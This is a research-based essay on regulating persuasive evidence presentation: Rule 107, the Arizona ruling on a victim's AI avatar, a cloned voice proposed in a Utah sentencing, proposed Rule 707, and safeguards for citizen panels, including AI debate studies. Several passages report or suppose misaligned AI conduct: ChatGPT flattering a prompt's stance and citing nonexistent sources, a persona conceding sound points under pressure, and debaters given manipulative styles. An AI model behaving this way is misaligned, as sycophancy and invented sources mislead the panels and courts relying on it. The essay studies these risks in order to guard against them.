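Since December 2024, US federal courts have regulated presentation directly through Rule 107, which covers illustrative aids: diagrams, animations, computer simulations and other material that helps jurors understand evidence but is not itself evidence. Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) note in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* that the rule set the first codified standards for such aids in federal trials. North Dakota has had a matching rule since March 2026 (North Dakota Courts, *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*).

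A judge may allow an illustrative aid unless dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value in helping jurors understand the case. The committee note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* warns that a party might design an aid to "distort or oversimplify the evidence", or that jurors might mistake it for proof of what happened. The judge can ban the aid or order changes. Jurors normally cannot take it into deliberations, because they might then give too much weight to the witness who used it. The lawyers must enter it into the record when practicable, so that an appeal court can see what the jurors saw.

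An earlier draft of the rule required lawyers to give the other side notice of their aids (Judicial Conference, 2023). Most practicing lawyers who commented criticized this requirement, mainly because they expected it to cause extra work and disputes. The committee dropped it and left advance notice to individual judges. It also chose the same balance as Rule 403, which favors admitting the material. Both decisions make the rule easier to use but weaker as protection against a polished presentation. Without advance notice, an opponent who first sees a complex animation in court may not spot what is wrong with it.

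Judges can apply Federal Rule of Evidence 107 to each part of a presentation separately. In *Here's how to adjust to new Federal Rule of Evidence 107*, Maley quotes a December 2024 ruling by a federal court in California that excluded slides and animation two experts had relied on, but left open the use of individual slides if they met the rule's conditions.

No experiment appears to have tested Rule 107 itself. Its central question resembles the test proposed earlier for plain language, which is whether the presentation helps people separate strong evidence from weak. But a judge has to predict whether it will, and judges may miss flaws in the underlying science. Jones and Kovera's result also shows that being too strict can do harm, because the opposing expert in their study was useful only with a visual aid.

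The rule would cover an animation that accompanies a human expert. It is less suited to a persona that gives its own opinion, which is closer to the subject of proposed Rule 707. It also does not regulate a human witness's smile or tone of voice.

### The safeguards compared

Hans (2025) offers a useful counterweight to these mostly disappointing experiments.

*Juries Judging Science*, a review of jury research, reports that the strength of the evidence predicts real verdicts better than any other factor. However, judges or jurors rated the strength of the evidence in those studies, and both groups can miss the same flaws in scientific work.

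| Safeguard | How it should work | What the evidence suggests | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening (Rule 702, Daubert) | Judge keeps out unreliable opinions | Judges often miss flaws; admission may increase jurors' trust | Content |
| Exclusion (Rule 403) | Judge removes unfairly prejudicial material | No direct test with expert manner | Mostly content |
| Cross-examination | Questions expose flaws | Sensitivity to a missing control group, but not to harder flaws | Content; can also attack the person |
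| Opposing expert | Second expert explains flaws | Mostly scepticism; sensitivity with a visual demonstration | Content |
| Judge's instructions | Jurors learn what to consider | Little effect or scepticism; some benefit before the evidence | Content; some encourage use of manner |
| Distrust of "hired guns" | Jurors discount paid, frequent witnesses | Scepticism, especially about complex testimony | The expert's motives |
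| Court-appointed expert (Rule 706) | Neutral source replaces or joins partisan ones | Mixed influence; sensitivity untested | The expert's independence |
| Experts heard together | Experts narrow and discuss their disagreements | No gain in comprehension; partisanship remained | Content and format |
| Blinded expert | Expert cannot favor an unknown client | Large effect on verdicts in either direction; sensitivity untested | The expert's independence |
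| Illustrative aids (Rule 107) | Judge limits misleading visuals | No direct test | Presentation, but not a witness's manner |

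## How have courts treated synthetic speakers and machine-made opinions?

Courts have mainly asked whether a synthetic speaker's words are reliable and whose words they are. In September 2026, an Arizona appeals court threw out a prison sentence because the trial judge had relied on a video in which a dead man seemed to speak words that his sister had written. Federal rule-makers are working on how to handle AI-generated opinions when no expert is in court to answer for them. Neither approach would do much about a persona that presents accurate material in an appealing way.

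### A statement from a dead man

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation at a red light in Arizona. A jury found Horcasitas guilty, but a court vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected his claim of self-defense and convicted him of manslaughter.

Ten people spoke at the sentencing hearing on May 1, 2025, and the judge also had nearly 50 letters from family and friends. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to write a statement of her own. According to CBS News' *Man murdered in 2021 "speaks" at killer's sentencing hearing*, the words came easily once she imagined what her brother would say to the man who killed him. Her husband made a video in which an imitation of Pelkey's face and voice delivered her script.

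The figure first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", but later called the video "a true representation" of who he was. It told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness. The video also included real footage of Pelkey.

Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI," and added that the forgiveness felt genuine. He seems to have understood that the words came from Pelkey's family. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". Yet in the next sentence he said that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", as if the words were Pelkey's own.

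Lang then imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal judges' opinion at length, this was both the standard term and the maximum, because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. The defense had asked for seven years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years according to Bot Mutiny, or nine and a half according to WOKV.

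### Why the appeal judges rejected the video

Horcasitas argued that the video violated his right to due process. He said it carried "undue emotional weight" and that the lifelike figure made imagined statements seem authoritative and authentic. Some coverage wrongly attributes the quoted phrase to the court. His lawyer, who told ABC News that nobody had warned him about the video, had not objected at the hearing. The appeal judges so reviewed the case only for fundamental error, which is harder for a defendant to establish.

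The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, the script reflected what she believed he would have said, and it matched something Pelkey had written, which his brother had read aloud in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was like any other video at a sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

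On September 30, 2026, the three judges upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. They did not object to the genuine footage, but they did object to the rest, starting from *State v. Rose*, an earlier Arizona case about the murder of a police officer. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) recounts that the sentencing judge in that case had seen photographs of the officer's children at his grave, which a higher court thought came close to being unfairly prejudicial. Those photographs recorded something that had happened, but the appeal judges wrote that the AI video crossed the line because it showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

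Wales was entitled to tell the court that her brother, Pelkey, would have forgiven Horcasitas. The video turned her belief into a statement by Pelkey, which the judges said "erases the interpretive distance" between the two. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote, pointing to the figure's claim to be a true representation.

Finally, they considered whether the error had mattered. They could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but Lang's remarks left "no question it played a role". Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, reports that they concluded the judge had relied on the video and the resulting prejudice had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

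Much of this reasoning concerns what the simulated speaker claims. "My brother would have forgiven you" and "I forgive you" are different claims, and only Pelkey could have made the second. A simulated expert can create the same problem by telling a panel, "I have examined these results and I am satisfied," when perhaps no person carried out the examination. A persona that reads out a real evaluator's signed conclusion and names the evaluator avoids this problem, so the Arizona judges' main objection would not apply to it, even if its delivery is charming.

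Their point about disclosure would hold even if everyone read the label and took it seriously, because labeling invented words does not make them the victim's own.

### The family's reply

Wales told Gault that the family would return for the new hearing and that she was prepared to read the script herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. She stressed that no jury ever saw the video and that her husband made it only after the guilty verdict. She also thought critics had judged Lang unfairly on a soundbite, since he spoke for about half an hour and, by her account, mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes that he refers to it several times in the excerpt of his remarks in the opinion.

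She did not deny wanting to influence the judge. She compared the video to a powerful film and asked why a family should have to convey 37 years of someone's life without such help. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), she says her goal was to "humanize Chris". That is a fair defense of emotion at a sentencing hearing, where victims are supposed to describe their loss, but it would be a poor one in a technical briefing.

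Gault reports that Lang will conduct the resentencing. That would come unusually close to the comparison J(c, s1) − J(c, s2), in which the same listener hears the same script from a different speaker. But Lang will remember the video and know why the appeal judges rejected it, so a lower sentence could result from the video's absence, the ruling, or second thoughts about the case.

### Did the video make the sentence longer?

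The sentence is weak evidence that it did. Lang gave more than prosecutors had requested for manslaughter, and said so at the time. But Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, for which he received more than two years. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that prosecutors wanted him to serve the two sentences consecutively, but Lang let them run concurrently. By that account, Horcasitas would serve less total time than the state had requested.

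The video could have influenced the sentence in either direction. Its message of forgiveness could have made Lang more lenient, perhaps by letting the sentences run concurrently. It also made Pelkey vivid and likeable, which could have made his death seem to deserve a longer term. Lang had also heard about Pelkey's character from other people that day. The appeal judges did not need to separate these influences to decide that the procedure was unfair, but estimating the size of a persona's effect would require a comparison that a single sentencing cannot provide.

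In the Arizona case, the judge knew that the speaker was artificial and still responded to it warmly. After the hearing, one commentator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that people should assume an experienced judge can separate emotion from a video's message, but that the analysis would be very different with a jury. The ruling casts some doubt on that assumption about judges.

Pelkey's case does not establish that a lay panel would be even more vulnerable than Lang. Pelkey's likeness spoke as a victim, about grief and mercy, and Lang did not have to trust a technical method. Lang also decided alone, while members of a panel can challenge one another, although discussion sometimes magnifies a shared leaning.

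Another court had a much less sympathetic artificial speaker. CBS News mentions a New York man without a lawyer who used an AI-generated avatar to argue his case by video. The judges realized within seconds that the man on the screen did not exist. Recognizing a synthetic speaker is probably enough when deception is the main problem, but Lang had also recognized the synthetic speaker in the other case.

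### Real testimony in a cloned voice

A dispute in Utah comes closer to isolating the effect of presentation, because the words are the victim's own. Douglas Lovell murdered Joyce Yost in 1985 to stop her from testifying against him in a rape trial. Courts have twice sentenced him to death and twice overturned the sentence. According to KSL's *Tech experts warn against using AI clone of murdered woman's voice*, prosecutors preparing for his third sentencing asked to play the jury an AI imitation of Yost's voice. They made it with ElevenLabs software, using recordings of her speech and the transcript of her testimony at a preliminary hearing.

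When a murder victim has left sworn testimony, courts usually have someone read the transcript aloud. KSL reports that no one has ever used a cloned voice to present such testimony in a potential death-penalty case.

The defense called two computer scientists from the University of Utah. Sameer Patil said that people tend to treat AI output as if it came from a human, so jurors might respond to the clone as the real Yost even after a warning. He also pointed out that a transcript leaves out inflection and rhythm. No recording of the testimony exists, so nobody can check whether the clone speaks the words as Yost did. Kenneth Marino added that ElevenLabs does not disclose its training data. The defense had subpoenaed the company for details but had received no reply by August 2026.

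The prosecutors want to keep c and choose s, as defined earlier. A clone that sounds frightened, angry or calm would give the testimony an emotional tone that the transcript cannot support.

A human reader's tone isn't Yost's either, and a talented reader might move the jury more than a flat synthetic voice would. But jurors can hear that the reader is someone else. With the clone, they may mistake a tremor invented by the software for a sign of what she remembered. This seems to me a stronger objection than the secrecy about training data, because even if ElevenLabs disclosed everything about that data, nobody could say how Yost sounded that day.

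Researchers could measure the effect by playing the clone to some mock juries and a human reading to others, then comparing their decisions. Judge Michael DiReda had no such experiment to draw on when the experts testified in August. He expected to rule by mid-November. The sentencing was due to begin in late February 2027, though the defense said it would probably seek a delay.

### Opinions with no expert to question

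Pelkey's and Yost's likenesses were supposed to speak for particular people. An AI system can also produce its own opinion, of the kind a court would normally hear from an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a gap in the US federal rules for such opinions. Furman chairs the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to those rules.

If a human expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But a party might offer the tool's output directly, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". Furman's example is facial recognition, where the person who ran the search may not know how the system works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to that witness, who offers no expert opinion. If it doesn't, the system's conclusion could reach the jury with less scrutiny than the same conclusion from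 a scientist.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The first version would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness to meet Rule 702's standards if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee preferred a separate rule because it had amended Rule 702 only in 2023 and did not want to add a section on machines to a general rule.

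The committee published the draft for comment in August 2025 but did not presume that it would become law. A few commentators thought it was premature because they saw no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that such evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted advance notice, and some wanted requirements separate from Rule 702, although the rules for AI evidence would then differ depending on whether an expert presented it.

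Some commentators thought a party should always need an expert to vouch for AI output. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable, even if no expert explains it.

At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the committee declined to recommend the rule for adoption but revised the text. The redraft covers a "product of artificial intelligence" that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The party offering the product must establish that it will help the judge or jury and meets Rule 702's conditions on data and methods. Ordinarily, the party must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances." The opponent must get reasonable notice and a fair chance to respond.

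As of Furman's report, the committee planned to study Rule 707 further at its next meeting. It also intended to take up deepfakes at that meeting, as a separate problem. Rule 707 concerns output that everyone knows is AI-generated, not forgeries that someone passes off as real.

### What Rule 707 would do about a persona

Suppose the developer in the invented Brussels example offered a US federal court a persona's opinion that the brownout system is ready for use. If an engineer gave that opinion, the judge would apply Rule 702. Under the redrafted Rule 707, the developer could not avoid this scrutiny by offering the persona's opinion alone. It would normally have to produce a human who could explain the system, and the other side could question that person.

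This would restore some accountability, though perhaps of the wrong kind. An expert on language models might be able to explain how the persona turns a report into answers but know nothing about ventilators or electricity supply. Under the rule, the judge would still have to ask whether the opinion rested on sufficient data, and the developer's selection of the 200 cases should make that harder to show. In experiments, judges have often missed such flaws.

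The case for requiring an expert is also stronger for personas than for facial recognition. Testers can run a facial recognition system on thousands of faces whose identities they know and report how often it errs. They have no known answers against which to check a persona's opinion that a new system is safe enough to use, so a validation record would be much less useful to a judge assessing that opinion.

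The rule would probably matter most for a live persona that composes its own testimony. In a scripted video, the opinion is the scriptwriter's, and the law already restricts a party from presenting an absent person's opinion in this way. The redraft's definition of AI also fits the live persona better, since it covers systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" and doesn't mention producing a face or a voice.

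Like Rule 702, the redraft does not regulate manner of delivery, so a persona's delivery would fall under Rule 403. The notice requirement could help indirectly, because an opponent who knew about a persona in advance could ask for a plain transcript instead.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead fill the gap by treating AI statements as hearsay. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom that someone repeats in court to prove it is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement.

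According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbor had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually exclude that testimony. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, some of which would still be admissible under the existing exceptions.

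The committee kept the idea behind the proposed federal rule but redrafted the text, so Bellin's statement that the rule "did not survive its public comment period" is true only of the original wording.

The committee had considered the hearsay rule and thought it a poor fit. Furman explains that the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin could reply that this is a good reason to keep the AI's statement out. A party who wanted to use the statement would then have an incentive to call an expert who had checked it, and Rule 702 would apply to that expert.

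The hearsay exceptions might be harder to adapt. For example, courts admit some startled exclamations on the theory that a shocked person has no time to invent a lie. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which can produce a falsehood as quickly as a fact. Exceptions that depend on how an organization routinely makes and checks its records would be easier to adapt.

A live persona complicates both positions because a lawyer could question it. Its answers might expose a contradiction or a gap in the tests. But a persona cannot fear a perjury charge, and one that tends to agree with whoever is speaking might concede a sound point under pressure as readily as a weak one. The opposing lawyer would then win the exchange without showing anything about the evidence.

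## What could a citizen panel or oversight board do?

A panel can read the evidence before it hears from the simulated expert, require every presenter to use the same format, and have members rate the evidence privately before they discuss it. Nobody has tested these measures on a real panel facing a simulated expert. A panel can also hear from rival AI experts, which is the option with the most direct evidence. In two recent studies, people became more accurate after reading a debate between two AI systems but not after hearing from a single AI adviser. However, a manipulative style can still help whichever side uses it.

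### What a panel has in place of a court

In court, a judge can keep weak testimony out, an opposing lawyer has a reason to attack what gets in, and a higher court can undo the result. A citizen panel usually has none of these safeguards. The organizers pick most of the witnesses, members do their own questioning, and nobody rehears the evidence afterwards.

An advisory group is the closest thing a citizen panel has to a judge. Under Involve's *Standards for citizens' assemblies*, an independent group reviews the main decisions about agenda and design, and organizers work at arm's length from whoever commissioned the assembly. Involve says organizers sometimes also appoint an expert lead, respected for knowledge and impartiality, to advise on speakers and materials. ClimateXChange (2023), a Scottish research center, has a similar group set the scope of the evidence and insists that its members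 hold a range of positions. It also recommends giving jurors some choice of witnesses, and raises the option of having several witnesses answer questions together. Each witness could then hear the others' answers and object to them, which would do a little of what opposing counsel does in court.

The Government of Jersey has described a more active check. During a citizens' jury, an expert listens to the speakers' presentations and answers to make sure they are accurate, recaps the information if necessary, and stays available while jurors deliberate. An independent panel scrutinizes the process, but the government approves the choice of speakers, which would be a problem if it were about to buy the AI system under review.

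Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues found little guidance on some of the problems of involving experts in citizens' juries (*Experts and evidence in deliberation*, 2020). *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) reported that there was no detailed, transparent account of how organizers find and select experts.

Unlike a one-off jury, a standing oversight board can return to a case. It could log each claim a persona makes and compare it with what happens after the system goes into use. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a bad adviser only when someone told them which answers had been wrong. The board could also have different members hear the same evidence from a different presenter, which is probably the closest it can come to an appeal.

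### Where proposals for AI in assemblies draw the line

In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray suggests that practitioners test language models as facilitators or even expert witnesses, alongside human experts. In Mowbray's trials, ChatGPT produced helpful briefings on assisted dying, but it tended to agree with the stance of the prompt and often cited sources that did not exist. Newer models may invent fewer sources. The tendency to agree with the prompt is harder to fix, because a sponsor can ask for a one-sided briefing.

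Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, are more cautious. They judge a tool by whether it leaves people better or worse at deliberating once it is removed. On that basis, they welcome AI that turns a dense information pack into a podcast or video, or sorts members' questions for a human expert. They oppose AI that weighs competing views for members or replaces human stakeholders, and they want human specialists involved in building the evidence base. They also doubt that simulated testimony could have done what real testimony did in Ireland's assembly on abortion. They acknowledge that few of these tools have been properly tested, so their classification rests mostly on reasoning.

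A simulated expert that reads out a vetted script doesn't fit neatly into their categories. It changes the format of the evidence, which they allow, but it also takes the place of an expert. They worry mainly that members will lose skills, which is a different problem from distortion. A video made from an accurate information pack could pass their test and still sway people through the presenter's manner.

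### Text before the face

If members read a plain summary and score the evaluation before they see the persona, its face and voice cannot affect the first score. If a member then gives 55 after reading and 68 after watching, the increase needs explaining, because the video added no evidence. The video may have clarified a difficult point, or the member may just have found the persona pleasant.

The evidence for this measure is thin. Younan and Martire showed with transcripts that text can also convey manner, so someone other than the sponsor should write the summary. Marusich and colleagues found that even neutral wording can increase reliance without improving accuracy, though their results weakly suggest that plain text is better. Among people who read neutral explanations, 31% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read persuasive ones, but that difference could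 be due to chance.

The summary costs little to produce, though it takes up members' time and suits confident readers best.

### The same format for every presenter

Climate assemblies already standardize some of how experts present. In Climate Assembly UK's *Weekend 1 Panel 1 speaker briefing*, the organizers gave each speaker ten minutes, held up timing cards, and warned that they would stop anyone who ran over, in fairness to the others. They also supplied a slide template and asked for drafts in advance. With simulated experts, organizers could go further and require the same voice, pace and appearance. A common word limit may matter more, since the amount of argument seemed to persuade people more than charm did.

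A standard style makes presenters easier to compare, but style still affects the scores. In the invented Brussels example, the weak evaluation passes if every persona is friendly and fails if every persona is curt. The organizers now choose the style instead of the sponsor, and their choice can still change the decision.

A tired or abrasive human critic may be at a disadvantage when speaking after a simulated expert that never loses patience. Organizers could have the same synthetic voice read every opening statement, including the critic's, and let the humans answer members' questions in their own voices. Members would miss anything the critic's manner might have revealed during the opening, but that is probably not much.

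### Publishing the script and naming a person

Organizers should name the sponsor and publish what the persona will say. Involve already expects organizers to publish speaker lists and briefing materials in full, and DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* recommends publishing recordings of those who present evidence. For a live persona, organizers should publish its instructions, the documents it can draw on and a record of its answers. The sponsor should also disclose how many versions of the persona it tried on test audiences.

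Publication helps mainly because outsiders can check the material. An electrical engineer or a patients' group might notice that the developer's tests left out homes with medical equipment. Publication probably does less to protect members from the persona's manner, since people can know who wrote a synthetic speaker's words and still respond to the speaker. Publishing takes little work, though companies may argue that their instructions are confidential.

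A named human should also take responsibility for the content and appear before the panel. That person can say "we didn't test those homes" and explain why, while a persona restricted to its script cannot. Since the script's author will usually work for the sponsor, a panel would also want an independent checker like Jersey's.

Having an engineer present costs more, and the engineer's manner could again influence the panel. A trusted engineer could even make a weak script more convincing by standing next to it. No experiment has tested whether panels catch more errors when such a person is present. The main argument for it is that someone with a reputation to lose has a reason to correct the record.

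### Rating the evidence before discussing it

Members could each fill in a short form alone before the group talks. In the Brussels case, they might record who chose the test cases, which homes those cases left out, whether the developer reported every failure, and whether anyone outside the company repeated the tests. For each answer, they would cite a page of the evaluation or write "not stated", and they would give an overall score only after answering every question. The eight aspects of expert evidence that Younan and Martire used would be a good starting point for the form.

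Breaking a judgment into parts should make it harder for a good general impression to decide the whole judgment. Having members answer privately also preserves what each of them noticed before a majority forms.

The experimental support is indirect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly followed or overrode an AI in 61.8% of trials when they saw only its overall advice. The figure rose to 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. That gain is modest, and because the AI was right 75% of the time, people would still have done better by always following it.

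In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. Those whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others were right 46% of the time. Nobody told them to focus on physical evidence, so people who were already better at solving the stories may have just explained their answers differently. Liu and colleagues suggest asking people who judge debates to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, but they did not test this.

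Some Japanese assemblies already do something similar, according to Chwalisz and colleagues. After an expert has spoken, each member uses an app called Cartographer to work out what they think and what they don't yet understand. Their small group then reviews the results on a shared screen. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the app's developers, warns that the order of the questions and the wording of summaries still influence what people think.

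A rating form has the same weakness, and members may also stop looking once they have filled in every box. The advisory group, not the sponsor, should write the form, and it should end with a question about what the evaluation doesn't cover.

### One AI adviser or two

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue opposite sides of a question. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. In results up to 2024, debate mainly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and was less reliable otherwise.

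Researchers have since compared debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is true.

| Correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged factual claims over three rounds of argument and could question the AI. Among people with mainstream views, debate clearly beat the single adviser, by 15 points. Among skeptics, the advantage was about five points and could be due to chance.

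Much of the difference came from bad advice. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

These advisers were right only about half the time, by design, and a real persona should do better. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges with a single adviser ended up correct 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% when it did not. If those rates stayed the same for an adviser that is right a share q of the time, it would match the debate when

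0.84q + 0.37(1 − q) = 0.70,

which gives a q of about 70%. A single adviser more reliable than that would beat the debate. Rival experts are therefore a kind of insurance, and a panel has good reason to want it because it cannot know how reliable the developer's persona is on the questions that matter most.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. More people in the debate group started out wrong, which left more room for improvement, so the group's large gain may overstate the benefit of debate. The final scores differ by about nine points, with a margin of error of roughly 15, so this study alone does not establish that debate is better.

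Some participants then discussed the debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes. Accuracy hardly changed, from 63% to 62%. Group votes were right 62.5% of the time, barely more often than individuals, although Carro and colleagues credit voting with the largest gains. Weighting the votes by confidence raised their accuracy to 65%. A citizens' jury has days to talk, so these results mainly suggest that it would lose little by recording private judgments first.

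### Rivals do not cancel out style

Liu and colleagues tested whether one debater can gain an unfair advantage. They wrote 68 AI debates based on four detective stories, and in most of them rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, heavier in jargon, logically flawed or anchored to an early piece of information. Each of 369 people read one debate. The rewriting raised a side's share of verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 14, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

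That figure measures the gain over a plain debate. The first speaker won 67% of verdicts when its own arguments were manipulated and 50% when its opponent's were, so moving the manipulation from one side to the other changed its win rate by 17 points.

Some of these differences were in content as well as style, since the longer version contained an extra reason and a logical fallacy is a flaw in content. Jargon is the closest to a pure difference in style, but its estimated effect of seven points could be due to chance. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, which makes the effect larger than a typical change of wording would produce. A sponsor who tries out versions on test audiences does something similar. Nobody in the study heard only one adviser, so it cannot show whether a rival weakens the effect of style.

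People also tended to side with whoever spoke first. Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order the same within each story, so the first speaker may simply have accused the more suspicious character. Organizers could easily guard against an order effect by having half the panel hear the rivals in the opposite order.

Adding more advisers may not help a panel. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people made more accurate predictions with three AI advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. Participants relied too much on advisers who agreed with each other. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. A panel should count three personas as one opinion if they agree because the same company configured them.

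A fair rival simulated expert needs an equally capable model, the same format and the full evaluation report. Without the report, it could not detect that the tests left out some homes. It also needs funding and a sponsor with no stake in the outcome. The main danger is that a rival makes sound evidence look disputed, as opposing experts have done in mock trials. Debate researchers make each side defend its assigned answer to the end, but a panel's rival could be instructed to concede any point it cannot answer from the report.

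### Testing a persona on outsiders

Organizers could measure a persona's style effect before the panel sees it. They would show some people the planned video and others a plain reading of the same script, and ask both groups to score the evaluation from 0 to 100. The number of people needed for each version is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Suppose the standard deviation is 24 and organizers want to detect a 12-point effect, about the size of the penalty for a dislikeable expert in the mock-jury studies. Then n = 2 × 24² × 2.8² / 12², or about 63.

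| Effect to detect | People per version | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12-point style effect | 63 | 126 |
| 6-point style effect | 252 | 504 |
| 8-point drop in the quality effect | 283 | 1,132 |

The last row covers the more important question of whether the persona makes people worse at telling a strong evaluation from a weak one. Answering it requires four versions, because organizers must test each manner with each evaluation. The eight points match the drop in the invented Brussels table.

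A panel is too small to run this test on itself. If a citizens' jury of average size (34 members) split into halves, it could reliably detect only effects of about 23 points or more, and an assembly of 90 could detect only effects of about 14 points or more. Splitting the panel would also mean that members saw different presentations before deliberating together. The test therefore needs an outside sample, ideally drawn from the same population as the panel. At the base fee Liu and colleagues paid participants, $4.50 for about 15 minutes, the smallest test would cost about $570 plus recruitment fees.

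A result of "no significant difference" would not show that the persona has no effect. With 63 people per version, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Organizers would need roughly 400 people per version to have a good chance of ruling out an effect as large as five points. The sponsor should not run the test, because it could repeat the test until a version passed. If the persona will answer questions live, organizers can test recorded answers to likely questions, but not answers it hasn't given yet.

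### What a plain presentation might cost

Much of this could make the evidence harder for members to understand. Chwalisz and colleagues point out that information packs are often long and text-heavy, and that people with more time and education are more likely to read them. Experts also struggle to make their material engaging. Chwalisz and colleagues add that online tools limited to text lose tone, facial expression and body language, and with them the emotions that help people make sense of facts. Members given a dull document might learn less, and those who stop reading may defer to whoever on the panel sounds most confident.

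That is a good argument against giving members only text, but a weaker one against starting with text, since a video can follow once members have recorded a first judgment. Organizers can also keep whatever helps people understand, such as short sentences, captions and diagrams, and have a plain voice read the summary aloud for anyone who finds reading difficult. Emotion can come from people with something at stake, such as a resident who depends on a ventilator, instead of from the developer's persona.

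Organizers can use the pre-test to judge a livelier presentation by the standard proposed earlier for plain language. If they add a few comprehension questions and include both a strong and a weak evaluation, they can see whether the lively version teaches people more and helps them tell the strong evaluation from the weak one. If it only raises the scores people give both evaluations, the panel loses little by doing without it.
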